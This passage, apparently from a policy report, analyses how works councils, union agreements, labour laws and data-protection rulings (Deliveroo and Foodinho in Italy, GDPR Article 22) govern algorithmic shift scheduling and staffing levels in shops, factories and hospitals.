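In the shop, the council could insist on rules for Friday shifts and on excluding sick leave from the score. In the factory, the employer could move the customer's order without the council's agreement, but would need that agreement for the extra Saturday shift that the move requires. Because the production plan would depend on the council's decision, all 14 people would be protected without any of them having to complain.

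The rise from 60 to 70 transactions is harder to challenge, because German works councils have a strong say in when people work but a much weaker one in how many work together. Employers must inform the council about their staffing plans and discuss the consequences, but they don't need its agreement on how many people to employ. A council can argue that an excessive pace endangers health, which is also subject to codetermination. But in 2018 the state labour court of Schleswig-Holstein set aside a conciliation committee's decision that fixed minimum numbers of nurses for hospital wards.

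Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess AI, so the council no longer has to prove that it needs one. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides must still agree on the person and the cost.

None of this helps employees who have not elected a works council. Employees can elect one in a business with at least five permanent staff, and a shop with twelve workers would have a one-person council, but most small German firms have none. *Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector* therefore uses differences in workers' power to explain how codetermination works in practice for German couriers.

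### What unions and employers have agreed

Some agreements restrict the software, some restrict the workload, and some only require the employer to give notice before acting. The four below show this range.

After a strike in autumn 2021, Berlin's Charité university hospital and the union ver.di agreed on staffing ratios for its wards. Nurses who repeatedly work understaffed shifts earn time off. The agreement applies whether a manager or a program sets staffing levels, though it isn't about AI. If a program repeatedly assigns nurses to understaffed shifts, the hospital owes them time off, so it has a reason to enter the agreed ratios into the program as minimums.

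This remedy covers the staffing level, which individual review and the suppliers' terms mostly don't. The nurse doesn't have to show that anyone made a decision about her, only the agreed number and how many colleagues were on the ward. But a hospital that can't recruit enough nurses will find it harder to staff the wards while some nurses take their time off.

**Hotels in Las Vegas.** In November 2023, the Culinary Workers Union concluded five-year agreements with the casino companies MGM Resorts, Caesars and Wynn. The union reported that the agreements require advance notice of new technology that affects jobs and let the union bargain over systems that track employees' location. It also reported lower room quotas for housekeepers.

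A room quota works like the shop's target of transactions per cashier. A hotel with 280 rooms to clean needs 20 housekeepers if the quota is 14 rooms each, and 22 if it is 13. Lowering the quota by one room therefore adds two shifts, which a manager could not do by rearranging the names on the list.

Just Eat's food delivery company in Spain signed an agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT in December 2021. The company must tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions, including the distribution of hours. The agreement also provides for human supervision of these systems and a joint committee on algorithms. The committee can question how the software distributes work, but the right to information does not include a veto over new ranking rules.

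**Banking in Spain.** The national banking agreement of 2021, between the employers' association AEB and unions including CCOO and UGT, contains the clearest individual right of the four. Employees have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables, except where the law allows them. An employee who disagrees with such a decision can ask people designated by the bank to intervene.

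The banking clause closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR and has the same main gap, since it doesn't help when a manager approves what the software proposed. But it gives the unions a stake in compliance, because a bank that breaks the clause also breaks its agreement with them.

Some agreements instead govern how employers buy software. At a German telecommunications company, management must consult the works council before it buys new technology and set out the digital measures it plans for the next two years. It has also agreed to use AI to improve the working environment and protect workers' privacy. Early consultation matters because a vendor can change a rota program far more cheaply before delivering it.

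A numerical limit on workload has to be precise to have any effect. In the shop, an agreed maximum of 65 transactions per cashier would bring back the eighth cashier on Friday, because 480 divided by 65 is 7.4 and the software rounds up. But in an hour with 420 transactions, the shop needs 7 cashiers whether the limit is 60 or 65. If the employer can still change the forecast, it can undo the limit by predicting fewer customers. An agreement on the target should therefore also let representatives compare the forecasts with actual sales.

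### The consultation experiment in three German firms

In Milanez's simulation for the OECD, described earlier, workers, managers and works council representatives were able to agree on a design that they thought improved the jobs while keeping the productivity gains. This counts against the assumption that every concession to workers reduces the firm's output. If managers had been willing to accept only the most productive design, consultation could have done little more than explain it.

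The result is easiest to apply where a system has settings that matter to workers but hardly affect output. In the shop, if everyone earns the same wage, representatives could insist on rotating Friday shifts without raising the wage bill. Going from seven cashiers back to eight would add the extra cashier's wages, which the employer may not recover in sales. An agreement on the rotation is therefore little evidence that the two sides would agree on the eighth cashier.

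The experiment also can't show how long an agreed design would last. In a real shop, head office may raise the target again after a bad quarter, and a vendor's update may change the ranking. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, in more sectors and other countries. A useful next study would introduce a scheduler in several comparable shops, let representatives help design it in half of them, and compare sales, sick leave, staff turnover and unwanted changes in hours over a year.

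### The two kinds of contract compared

Works agreements and union agreements differ in law, but both let workers help write the rule. AI suppliers write their terms alone, and most employers can only accept them or choose another supplier.

| | AI supplier's terms | German works council | Union agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rule** | The supplier | The employer and the council, or a conciliation committee | The employer and the union |
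| **Who can invoke it** | The supplier | The council; workers too, for rights the agreement gives them | Usually the union; in many countries also the worker |
| **Shift assignment** | Explicitly covered by Anthropic, and by the others if the effect is serious enough | Agreement required | Covered if the parties include it |
| **Staffing level** | Generally not covered | Mostly information and discussion | Covered if the parties include it, as at Charité |
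| **Production schedule** | Generally not covered | Agreement required on resulting changes in hours | Covered if the parties include it |

One advantage of the supplier's term over both alternatives is that it doesn't depend on workers being organised. A shop with no union or works council must still review Claude's recommendations about shifts. For many workers in small firms, this may be the only rule that requires a person to look at a rota before it takes effect, though the workers can't enforce it.

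The protection a collective agreement gives also depends on the bargaining behind it. A union may give up a clause on software to get a bigger pay rise, and its members may prefer that. Rules based on seniority favour long-serving workers over new ones, who may be younger and have less influence in the union. An agreement on how the software ranks people should therefore still let each worker contest errors in her own record.

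### Employers' objections and the unions' reply

Employers' most practical objection to compulsory review is that it slows decisions down. If a cashier calls in sick at 7:30 and the shop opens at 8:00, the manager needs a replacement at once. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to check Claude's choice of replacement first, but the only manager may still be on her way to work, and a works council could hardly meet before the shop opens.

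Agreed rules can deal with most such cases. The employer and the council could agree in advance that the software offers the shift to available volunteers in a fixed order and that nobody is penalized for declining. The fixed order would also bring the use within Anthropic's exclusion, because Claude would not be judging anyone. The manager would need to step in only if nobody volunteered.

The weekly rota takes more time to review but is less urgent. In the supermarket with 60 workers, two minutes on each worker's week would take two hours, about 0.13% of the 1,500 hours on the rota. Most supermarkets could spare the time if head office counts the review as part of the manager's job and doesn't expect her to do it while serving customers.

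Delaying a system's launch can cost much more. Suppose a retail chain expects a new scheduler to save 100 paid hours a week. If negotiation and conciliation take twelve weeks, the chain loses 1,200 hours of savings and also pays for the committee. Employers also complain that a works council can use its power over the software to win concessions on other issues. The complaint is reasonable, because the council has the most bargaining power when the employer is in a hurry.

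A union can answer that the chain's employees are paid for the 1,200 hours, so they aren't simply waste. It can add that an employer loses little time by consulting while it is still choosing the software. The dispute becomes expensive when the employer shows the system to the council only after signing the contract and announcing the starting date.

Survey results from Germany suggest that companies can use AI productively under codetermination. In *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that three-quarters of managers and two-thirds of works council members saw productivity gains from AI. Only a minority of companies had used the gains to cut staff. Most were more interested in better products, fewer errors, less overtime and less intense work. These are the opinions of people in the firms, and they don't show whether the same firms would have gained more,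 or treated workers worse, without a council.

TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, also calls the existing protections inadequate in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), and treats the OECD's survey of managers as confirming unions' concerns about unchecked algorithmic management. An employer might find it quicker to consult only its shop managers about a new scheduler. Managers can judge whether the rota is practical, but they are less likely to object to a target of 70 transactions an hour if they will never have to meet it at the till.

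## Legal limits on hours, notice and minimum staffing

A staffing ratio like the one at Charité protects nurses only where a union is strong enough to win it, but legislators can impose similar limits on every employer in an industry. Most of these limits apply equally whether a manager or a program wrote the schedule, so workers don't have to prove how much the software decided.

### Notice and late changes in New York City

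Several US cities and the state of Oregon have fair-workweek laws, which make employers announce shifts in advance and pay for late changes. New York City's law has covered fast-food chains with at least 30 restaurants nationwide since November 2017. Employers must publish the schedule 14 days ahead and pay workers a fixed premium on top of their wages for any later changes.

| Notice of the change | Hours added or moved | Hours cut or shift cancelled |
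|---|---|---|
| Less than 14 days | $10 | $20 |
| Less than 7 days | $15 | $45 |
| Less than 24 hours | $15 | $75 |

At $17 an hour, a five-hour shift costs $85 in wages. Cancelling it ten days ahead saves the restaurant $65 after the premium, but cancelling it the evening before saves only $10. The restaurant can still cancel at the last minute, but has much less reason to. Scheduling software can count the premium as a cost. If it doesn't, it will recommend too many late cancellations.

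To add hours after publishing the schedule, the employer needs the worker's written consent by the start of the shift. It owes the premium even if she consents, unless she asked for the change or swapped shifts with a colleague. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how written consent releases the employer from paying under some of the other laws. Managers covered by those laws therefore have a reason to press workers for consent.

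The notice rules don't limit staffing levels. A restaurant that schedules seven people on Friday instead of eight owes no premium if it publishes the schedule two weeks ahead. However, since July 2021 a separate New York City law has required fast-food employers to have just cause or a genuine economic reason to cut a worker's hours by 15% or more after probation. The California cashier whose hours fell from 28 to 4 would have had a strong claim under that law if she had worked for a New York burger chain, and she would not have had to argue that the cut was discipline.

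### Rest and weekly hours in the EU

The EU's Working Time Directive of 2003 entitles workers to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24-hour period, a further 24 hours each week, and a break if they work more than six hours a day. They may not work more than 48 hours a week on average, including overtime. National laws can be stricter, and the directive allows exceptions, such as for senior managers.

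Software can easily apply the daily rest rule. If a cashier finishes at 22:00 on Thursday, the program can't give her a shift that starts before 9:00 on Friday.

The weekly limit is harder to check from one rota, because employers can usually average hours over up to four months. Over 17 weeks, the limit allows 816 hours. A factory worker could work 60 hours a week for eight weeks and still comply by averaging about 37 hours in the other nine. A manager who approves only this week's rota can't tell whether a 60-hour week is lawful without a running total, which a program can keep. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that member states must require employers to measure daily working time, since workers and inspectors could not otherwise verify compliance.

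Some countries let a worker agree individually to exceed the 48-hour average, and her employer may not punish her for refusing.

These rules limit how much people work, so they don't help the shop worker who loses her Friday shift. A 2019 directive on predictable working conditions gives her some protection if most of her schedule is unpredictable. She may refuse work assigned without reasonable notice, and national law must provide compensation if her employer cancels an agreed shift too late. Neither directive sets a minimum number of hours or cashiers.

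### California's hospital nurses

California's hospital regulation, *Nursing Service Staff* (2003), sets minimum staffing levels by limiting each licensed nurse to two patients in intensive care, four in an emergency department and, since 2005, five on a general medical or surgical ward. Hospitals must meet these limits at all times and may not average the numbers over a shift. A supervisor counts toward these limits only while caring for patients.

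The state government tried to postpone the reduction from six patients to five. A court blocked its emergency amendments, and the 2003 version remained in effect, according to a history note in the California Code of Regulations.

A ward with 30 patients therefore needs six nurses, and one with 31 needs seven. But the ratio is only a minimum. Every hospital must also have a patient classification system, which the California Code of Regulations' *Patient Classification System* defines as a method for establishing staffing by unit, patient and shift. The system must reflect a registered nurse's assessment of each patient and take into account factors such as how ill patients are and how well they can care for themselves. If it shows that the 30 patients need seven nurses, the hospital must assign seven.

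For every shift, the hospital must record the staff the classification system required, the staff who worked, and the difference. State inspectors assess both the ratios and the classification system, according to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022).

At least once a year, a committee must review whether the system accurately measures patients' needs. At least half the committee's members must be registered nurses who provide direct care. If the review shows that the system needs adjusting, the hospital has 30 days to adjust it. All interested staff must have a way to comment on the system and the staffing plan.

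This rule is a rare case of the law requiring human oversight of a staffing level. It applies whether the hospital classifies patients with software or on paper, and the committee examines the method that produces the numbers. Under a similar rule, a shop would need a committee, with cashiers as half its members, to check each year whether its labour standard matched the actual work.

The committee's power is limited, though, because the nursing administrator appoints it and its yearly review can't add a nurse to a shift that is short-staffed that night. The California Nurses Association's *Comments on Questions for Stakeholder Meeting* (2025), submitted to the state, alleges that hospitals often adjust classification systems to fit a budget. The union was campaigning for stricter rules, but if it is right, the review has not prevented the abuse it was best placed to find. The union wants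 the bedside nurse's assessment to decide when a ward needs more staff.

Hospitals that treat only psychiatric patients had no such ratios until 1 June 2026, when emergency regulations took effect. *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* (Watkins and Stone, 2026) reports that at least four counties lost psychiatric beds in the first week. The average loss was 15% of a county's beds. The hospital association objects that the rules don't allow for lower staffing at night, when patients sleep. Nursing organisations answer that general hospitals have worked with ratios for more than two decades.

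The closures show that an employer can meet any staffing ratio by serving fewer people instead of hiring more staff. One week is too short to tell whether the beds will stay closed. Hospitals that keep them open without enough nurses risk large fines. Since 31 January 2026, each day of a violation has counted separately, with a fine of $15,000 for the first and $30,000 for each later one, so a week could cost $195,000.

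### Workloads set by software in New South Wales and China

The Australian state of New South Wales chose a general safety duty instead of a numerical limit. In February 2026 its parliament amended the state's work health and safety law to cover digital work systems. The law defines these as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which includes almost any rota program.

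A business will have to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation of work by such a system doesn't put workers' health or safety at risk. Under section 21A in the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), it must consider whether allocating work "by or using" the system creates any of four risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
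- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

The upper house later amended the bill, but *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems* (McDonald, 2026) lists the same risks in the law as passed.

The wording could cover the shop's rise from 60 to 70 transactions per cashier per hour, even though head office chose the number and the software only applied it. The rise cuts the time for each customer from 60 seconds to about 51. Whether that is unreasonable would depend on factors such as how much the cashiers lift and when they get breaks. Without a numerical limit, the cashiers would have to argue that the faster pace puts their health at risk.

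The main duties don't appear to be in force yet. The amending act received assent on 18 February, but only provisions connected with preparing guidelines started then, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW. The guidelines will govern a new power for union officials who hold safety entry permits. If these officials suspect a breach, they will be able to require the employer, with at least 48 hours' notice, to help them inspect the software. The remaining provisions can start no earlier than one month after the regulator publishes the guidelines, and its *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* sets out three stages of consultation before that.

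HR Leader's *The legal implications of the Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026) quotes Celia Antonovsky, chair of the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, who objects that fatigue and psychological injury are the same risks whether a human or a machine assigns the task. She is right about the harm, and the general duty of care already covered both cases. The inspection power probably adds more, because a labour standard built into software is hard for an outsider to find. Business groups fear that unions will use this power to intrude into company systems.

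The rest of Australia may follow. A national review of safety law has called for an AI strategy that addresses work allocation and intensity, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026).

Under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, platforms that use algorithms to coordinate work must protect workers' pay, rest and leave. They must design their systems for allocating orders and setting pay and working time accordingly. The rules set no maximum number of hours or orders. In guidance from 2021, the government told food delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" as the standard for assessing couriers. Neither text covers staff rotas in ordinary shops.

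### What happens when software applies the law

Lynn and colleagues found many practical problems with programming numerical limits, although these look easy to automate. Between November 2022 and August 2023, they interviewed eight regulators, six lawyers for employers, four worker advocates, seven scheduling managers and 13 workers about US fair-workweek laws. They also examined the websites of 38 scheduling products, 32 of which advertised features for complying with labour law.

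Some rules are unclear to the programmers who have to implement them. If a worker asks to go home early and is still paid for the full shift, the software may record a late change by the employer, and one lawyer was unsure whether a premium was due. The duty to offer shifts to current staff before hiring anyone new is awkward to program because separate parts of the software handle scheduling and hiring. Regulators said in interviews that they left some questions open on purpose, because employers could use detailed guidance to find loopholes.

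Vendors also have little commercial reason to adapt a national product to one city's law. One regulator found a program that first asked workers to waive their premium pay and showed the option to accept the pay only after they refused to waive it, which he called cheating.

Managers can undermine even well-designed software. Regulators saw some managers choose whichever reason for a schedule change avoided the premium, and others tell staff not to rely on the published schedule. Often, managers didn't want to take a worker off the till during a rush to record her consent, so they asked for it after the legal deadline had passed. Some managers and workers preferred phone calls, group chats or paper. One worker got a shift by asking his manager in person, although about 15 people had already applied for it in the software.

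Another manager's software marked a short rest period with a small triangle. She said the triangle was easy to overlook and wished the software would block the shift instead.

These workarounds make the records unreliable, which hinders enforcement. In Seattle, for example, an employer can be exempt from premium pay only if it talks to the worker individually and gets her consent. A ticked box doesn't prove that the conversation took place, and workers told regulators that it hadn't. Schedules, timesheets and payroll data often conflicted. Some agencies had data analysts, but newer ones lacked the staff and tools to process the data employers sent them.

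The law can also be too vague to enforce. Employers must give new workers a good-faith estimate of their hours, but one regulator didn't know what to do with the estimates because the law set no threshold for how far actual hours could differ.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers chose people with relevant experience and didn't speak to any software developers. But regulators and employers' lawyers, who usually oppose each other, described many of the same difficulties with consent and records.

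### Fixed limits or human review

Fixed limits are useful because they don't depend on a busy manager's attention or a worker's willingness to complain. The supermarket manager with 20 minutes to review 300 shifts will miss some short rest periods, while a program can check them all in a second and block any rota that breaks the rule. A reviewer responsible for the labour budget may also become more lenient when money is tight, but an 11-hour rest requirement doesn't change. Limits such as nurse ratios can also protect a whole group.

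One objection to fixed legal limits is that legislators can't foresee individual circumstances. Five patients recovering from routine surgery may need less care than three who are confused and keep trying to get out of bed, but a staffing ratio counts both kinds of patient equally. A parent might accept nine hours' rest on Thursday night in return for a free Saturday, but a law requiring longer rest would forbid it. Limits on hours or rest also wouldn't reveal that an attendance score had counted a funeral as an unexplained absence. And a minimum staffing level can become the normal one if managers stop asking whether a shift needs more people.

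Legislators can write exceptions for such cases, but Lynn and colleagues' interviews suggest that enforcement fails most easily when there are exceptions. If workers can consent to a shorter rest, a manager can press them to do so. New York requires written consent and a $100 payment when a fast-food worker closes one day and opens the next with less than 11 hours between the shifts. The payment makes employers less likely to ask, but it gives a low-paid worker a reason to accept a shift that leaves her exhausted.

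Lynn and colleagues don't settle how to balance full automation with human discretion. They think full automation can prevent violations efficiently if the software is correct, but if it isn't, errors may go unnoticed and build up. People using their discretion can deal with unforeseen situations, but they can also make mistakes or be coerced.

California's nurse-to-patient ratios suggest a way to combine a fixed legal limit with human judgment. A nurse's assessment can raise staffing above the minimum but not lower it, so once a ward is at the minimum, a manager gains nothing by pressing the nurse to understate how ill patients are. Under the same approach, a shop manager could lengthen the required rest period between shifts but not shorten it. Some workers would lose the freedom to accept a shorter rest, but that seems reasonable where refusing a manager is difficult.

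Legal limits work less well for deciding who gets scarce shifts, because minimum rest periods and staffing ratios don't determine which worker should have them.

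## Applying the rules to shift assignment, staffing levels and production schedules

In Italy, a court and the data protection authority have each ruled on a delivery platform whose software let the best-scoring riders book scarce shifts first. Both cases concerned who got the available work, not how much work there was. That distinction also largely determines which rules apply in shops and factories.

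### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Until November 2020, Deliveroo riders in Italy booked the following week's work sessions on Mondays. The 15% with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00. Each group chose from the sessions still open. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours when he was in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

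Two statistics, reliability and participation, determined which group riders were in. Reliability fell if riders booked a session and didn't log in within its first 15 minutes. Participation depended on how often they were available from 20:00 to 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. The same rider said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third.

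Three unions from the CGIL confederation sued Deliveroo. In the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), dated 31 December 2020, the judge found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A rider who missed her session to strike risked losing future work, just like one who missed it for no good reason. Deliveroo argued that a striker could log in and then make no deliveries. But riders had to be inside their delivery zone to log in, and the judge reasoned that going to work is incompatible with striking. She applied the same reasoning to riders who were ill, disabled or caring for a sick child.

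Deliveroo also argued that the system ignored everyone's reasons for missing a session. But its own witness said that staff restored riders' statistics in two situations: after an accident that affected consecutive shifts, and after an app crash. The judge concluded that the company could also make corrections for other good reasons and had chosen not to.

She ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 in damages, publish the ruling on its website and pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. She didn't order changes to the booking system, because Deliveroo had stopped using the statistics to ration access two months earlier. No rider received compensation for lost hours. No appeal ruling appears to have changed the outcome.

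### The two Foodinho decisions

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy. In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined it €2.6 million in its first decision about riders. According to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021), the company also had to check that its algorithms for booking and assigning orders did not discriminate. GRC World Forums reported that Foodinho had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention, give their view or contest a decision, such as one excluding them from work. Foodinho challenged the decision in court and said in December 2023 that the case was still pending.

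The authority investigated again after a rider died while making a delivery in October 2022 and the system sent his account an automatic message about its deactivation. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) describes an "excellence score" that determined who could book slots first. The score covered the last 28 days of work and gave recent days more weight. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work in busy weekend slots 17% and missed bookings 5%.

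Foodinho said it made no solely automated decisions. The authority disagreed, and its answers to the company's arguments are useful for any employer that ranks workers.

The company maintained that riders could book the slots they wanted, but its own data showed that some slots in Rome and Milan were full every day, so riders with low scores could not book them. The company had also justified the penalty for missed bookings by saying that an unused booking harmed other riders who could have taken the slot, which made sense only if slots were scarce. The authority concluded that the score significantly affected riders by increasing or reducing their opportunities to work.

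Foodinho argued that its staff provided human oversight by manually raising the number of places in a slot. Its expert had found 198 manual changes across Italy over seven days. The authority considered this far too few for a platform with thousands of riders, and noted that the expert had examined changes to scores and slots, not how riders got their scores. Similarly, a manager in the shop who adds an eighth cashier changes the staffing level but does not review anyone's attendance score.

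Riders could object to their customer ratings, but they couldn't see which order a rating came from, so they had little to base an objection on. Ratings were only one of the four parts of the score.

Foodinho's last argument was that it needed the automated decisions to perform its contract with the riders. The authority had not disputed this, but objected that the company lacked the safeguards that Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires even when the contract exception applies.

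The authority also examined how Foodinho closed accounts. Staff were supposed to check these cases, but some grounds for closure left them nothing to judge, such as a rider booking two slots on different days in under a second. A shop would have the same problem if its manager had to confirm that everyone scoring below 60 gets no Friday shift and the rule allowed no exceptions, because she could only verify the score.

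The second fine was €5 million. The authority gave Foodinho 60 days to introduce the safeguards, train its operators and let them disregard the algorithm's output. The company also had to test regularly whether the results were accurate, and check again for discriminatory use of customer ratings whenever it changed how ratings affected the score. According to Centro Diritti Umani, Foodinho said it would not contest these measures and would pay the reduced fine, which Italian law sets at half the original, or €2.5 million. The authority gave it another 90 days to comply.

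Two other courts had reached compatible conclusions. In November 2023 a Palermo court declared three of the score's four criteria discriminatory, and in March 2024 a Turin court also treated the score as producing solely automated decisions. None of these rulings binds courts outside Italy. But Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that the authority applied the GDPR, not the Platform Work Directive, which the EU had published only two days earlier. The GDPR is not limited to platforms, so the authority's reasoning could extend to a shop.

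Besides its finding on rankings, the authority held that Foodinho made solely automated decisions with a significant effect when its software assigned orders by vehicle, location, two distances and phone battery level. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, assigning deliveries by distance is generally not high-risk. A shop that switches off its attendance score may therefore avoid the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but still have to comply with Article 22.

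### Classifying five outputs

The table applies the rules to five outputs from the shop and the factory. It assumes both are in the EU and have no collective agreement on scheduling. "Settled" means the result follows from the wording of a law in force or from established case law. "Inferred" means the result rests on a reasonable reading of the law that no court has confirmed for a shop or a factory.

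| Output | Does it concern an identifiable person? | Is the effect significant? | Was a person really involved? | Settled | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** of 480 transactions | No | Not by itself | No | Article 22 does not apply. | The AI Act may cover the forecast if it is inseparable from a high-risk scheduler. |
| **Cut** from eight cashiers to seven | No | Yes for the group, which loses a shift and works faster | Yes, head office chose the target | The employer must protect workers' health. Larger employers must consult on substantial changes. | No cashier could use Article 22 even if software had set the target. |
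| **Ranking** for Friday shifts | Yes | Probably, if the same worker keeps losing shifts | No | A score can itself be the decision. Article 22 applies if the effect is significant. | Repeated losses count together. The AI Act's duties will apply from December 2027 if the software counts as AI. |
| **Same-day cancellation** of one cashier's shift | Yes | Probably not if it happens once | Only if a manager considers who should lose the shift | National law must provide compensation for late cancellation if her schedule is mostly unpredictable. | Article 22 may apply if the software keeps choosing the same person. |
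| **Saturday production run** needing 14 workers | Not until someone selects the crew, unless only 14 are qualified | Yes for some, who lose a free weekend | Yes, if the planner can refuse the move | Limits on rest and weekly hours apply. A German works council must agree to the extra shift. | Article 22 does not cover moving the order but may cover the selection of the crew. |

Some forecasts are about workers, such as a prediction of how many will be absent on Friday. An estimate that 6% of all staff will be off sick concerns nobody in particular. But if the software gives each worker a probability of absence and adds these up, it has profiled every one of them, even if the manager sees only the total. Using a worker's probability to decide whether she gets a shift would raise the same issues as the attendance score.

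The cut from eight cashiers to seven falls outside Article 22 for two independent reasons: a person chose the new target of 70 transactions, and the target isn't about anyone in particular. If head office instead let the software reset the target every Monday from the previous week's fastest hours, no person would be involved. But the target still wouldn't be about anyone in particular, so a cashier couldn't demand a review under Article 22.

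A same-day cancellation combines two decisions. If rain keeps customers away at 14:00, the software may first lower the evening's staffing level and then choose whose 17:00 shift to cancel. The duty manager may think carefully about whether the shop needs one fewer cashier, but then accept the name on the screen without considering it. Under the approach in the Foodinho case, her review of the staffing level would not count as human involvement in the choice of worker.

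### The argument that nobody can demand a review

It may seem to follow that staffing levels are beyond the reach of human review. The argument has three premises:

1. Rights to human review attach to decisions about individuals.
2. A staffing level is a number of people, and it names nobody.
3. A decision that names nobody is not a decision about an individual.

Therefore, nobody can demand human review of a staffing level.

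The first premise describes most of the rights to review fairly well. Article 22 refers to decisions concerning "him or her", platform workers can ask for review of decisions that affect them personally, and Anthropic's terms exclude business operations that don't decide about a specific individual. The committees that review how California hospitals calculate nurse staffing are one exception, but no individual nurse can require the committee to reconsider a particular shift. The second premise is true by definition. The third is less secure, and the word "nobody" in the conclusion goes further than the premises, which are only about individuals.

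### When everyone knows who will lose the shift

The third premise looks weak when the team is small. Personal data law protects people who can be identified indirectly, so leaving out a name does not by itself make a decision impersonal. If the effect on one worker is predictable, she can argue that setting the staffing level was in substance a decision about her.

How predictable the effect is depends on the rule for assigning shifts. Suppose all twelve workers are available on Friday, each shift lasts five hours, and the shop draws lots. Cutting the places from eight to seven lowers each worker's chance of working from 67% to 58%, an average loss of 25 minutes each. If the shop uses its ranking instead, the worker in eighth place loses all five hours and the other eleven lose nothing. Head office could identify her before deciding on the cut by running the software with both targets.

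This gives her objection some force, but it would go too far to accept it whenever an employer could predict who would lose out. Closing an hour earlier, or no longer selling fresh fish, can also have a predictable effect on one employee. It would be odd to treat the choice of opening hours as a decision about that employee just because the software ranks the staff.

A narrower test is whether the same person would lose under every possible way of assigning the work. If a shop employs one pharmacist on Sundays and decides to have none, she loses the shift whether the shop assigns work by seniority, attendance or lottery. The staffing level alone also determines who works in the factory if the Saturday line needs 14 trained operators and only 14 people have the training. If 20 people have it, someone still has to choose which 14 work, and that choice is the decision about an individual.

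By this test, the cashier in eighth place should contest the ranking, because another assignment rule would have left out someone else. An exception seems necessary if head office sets the number of cashiers at seven because it wants to get rid of her. That decision is about her, even if the number looks impersonal.

Winning this point may not help the pharmacist much. If a manager decided to close the counter on Sundays, the decision wasn't solely automated, so she can't use Article 22. She would benefit only if software decided on the cut without meaningful human involvement, or if she had a right that also covered decisions that software only supports.

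### When a staffing level fixes what follows

A second objection relies on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision even though the bank's refusal came later. The shop's software relies on the staffing level even more than the bank relied on the score, because it cannot assign an eighth shift if the level is seven. A court could therefore treat the staffing level as the decision too.

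The comparison fails because SCHUFA's score was about the woman who wanted the loan, so treating that earlier step as the decision didn't change whom the decision concerned. The same is true of treating the attendance score, rather than the Friday rota, as the decision, since that score is about the worker. But the target of 70 transactions isn't about her, because it would be the same if the shop employed twelve different people.

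The staffing level is still relevant to her case because it affects how much the ranking matters. In Foodinho, the score had a significant effect because many slots were full. If the shop has eight places, the order of the ranking makes no difference when only eight workers are available, but when twelve are available, it determines which four go without. An employer can therefore turn a harmless ranking into one that significantly affects people by cutting places, and so bring it under Article 22 even if the software stays the same.

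A worker who contests the ranking should therefore be able to find out how many places there were. A helpful explanation would tell her that she would have got the shift either with a higher attendance score or under the old target. The EU rules on explanations clearly support telling her about the score, because it concerns her own data. It is less certain that they require telling her about the target. Without that information, she may spend weeks disputing two late arrivals when the real cause was a decision at head office.

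### Other people who can challenge a staffing level

Other laws let some people and bodies demand a review without having to show that a decision was about them. A labour inspector can ask whether a pace of 69 transactions an hour is safe. A German works council can hold up the extra Saturday shift, although it has little say over the number of cashiers. Where a collective agreement sets staffing ratios, the union can enforce them.

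The Deliveroo case adds discrimination law to this list. Deliveroo objected that the unions had not shown that any of their members was a victim. The Tribunale di Bologna held that they didn't have to, because Italian law lets suitable organisations sue when nobody can directly identify the people harmed. The unions also didn't have to prove how the algorithm worked. They had to present facts that suggested discrimination, which can include statistics. Deliveroo then had to show that there was none, but it never explained exactly how it calculated riders' statistics.

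The Bologna reasoning could apply to factory production schedules, although this is an inference, since no court seems to have applied it to one. Suppose the planning software often moves orders to Saturday because it treats all days as equally good. The plan names nobody, but it puts workers who keep Saturday as a day of rest for religious reasons at a particular disadvantage. The employer would have to show that it had a legitimate aim and that Saturday work was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A late component for an urgent order would be a good reason. Regular Saturday runs would be much harder to defend if the planner could have scheduled them for a Thursday at the same cost. A case based on a single Saturday would be weak.

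Discrimination law still does not help the ordinary cashier. If the higher target affects all twelve workers about equally, it may be unpleasant and unwise without disadvantaging any protected group.

The rules on automated decisions normally don't let an individual worker demand human review of a staffing level, but representatives, inspectors and courts can sometimes examine the same decision under other laws.

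This division is sensible. If a chain has 40 shops with twelve workers each, 480 people could ask for a review of the same target, and 40 managers might give different answers. A single negotiation with representatives would be quicker, and the representatives could compare effects that no individual sees. Aloisi makes a related argument in *Regulating Algorithmic Management at Work in the European Union*. He argues that because data are relational, collective bodies are well placed to exchange information and bring claims. He also wants workers' representatives to help design the systems as well as contest their results.

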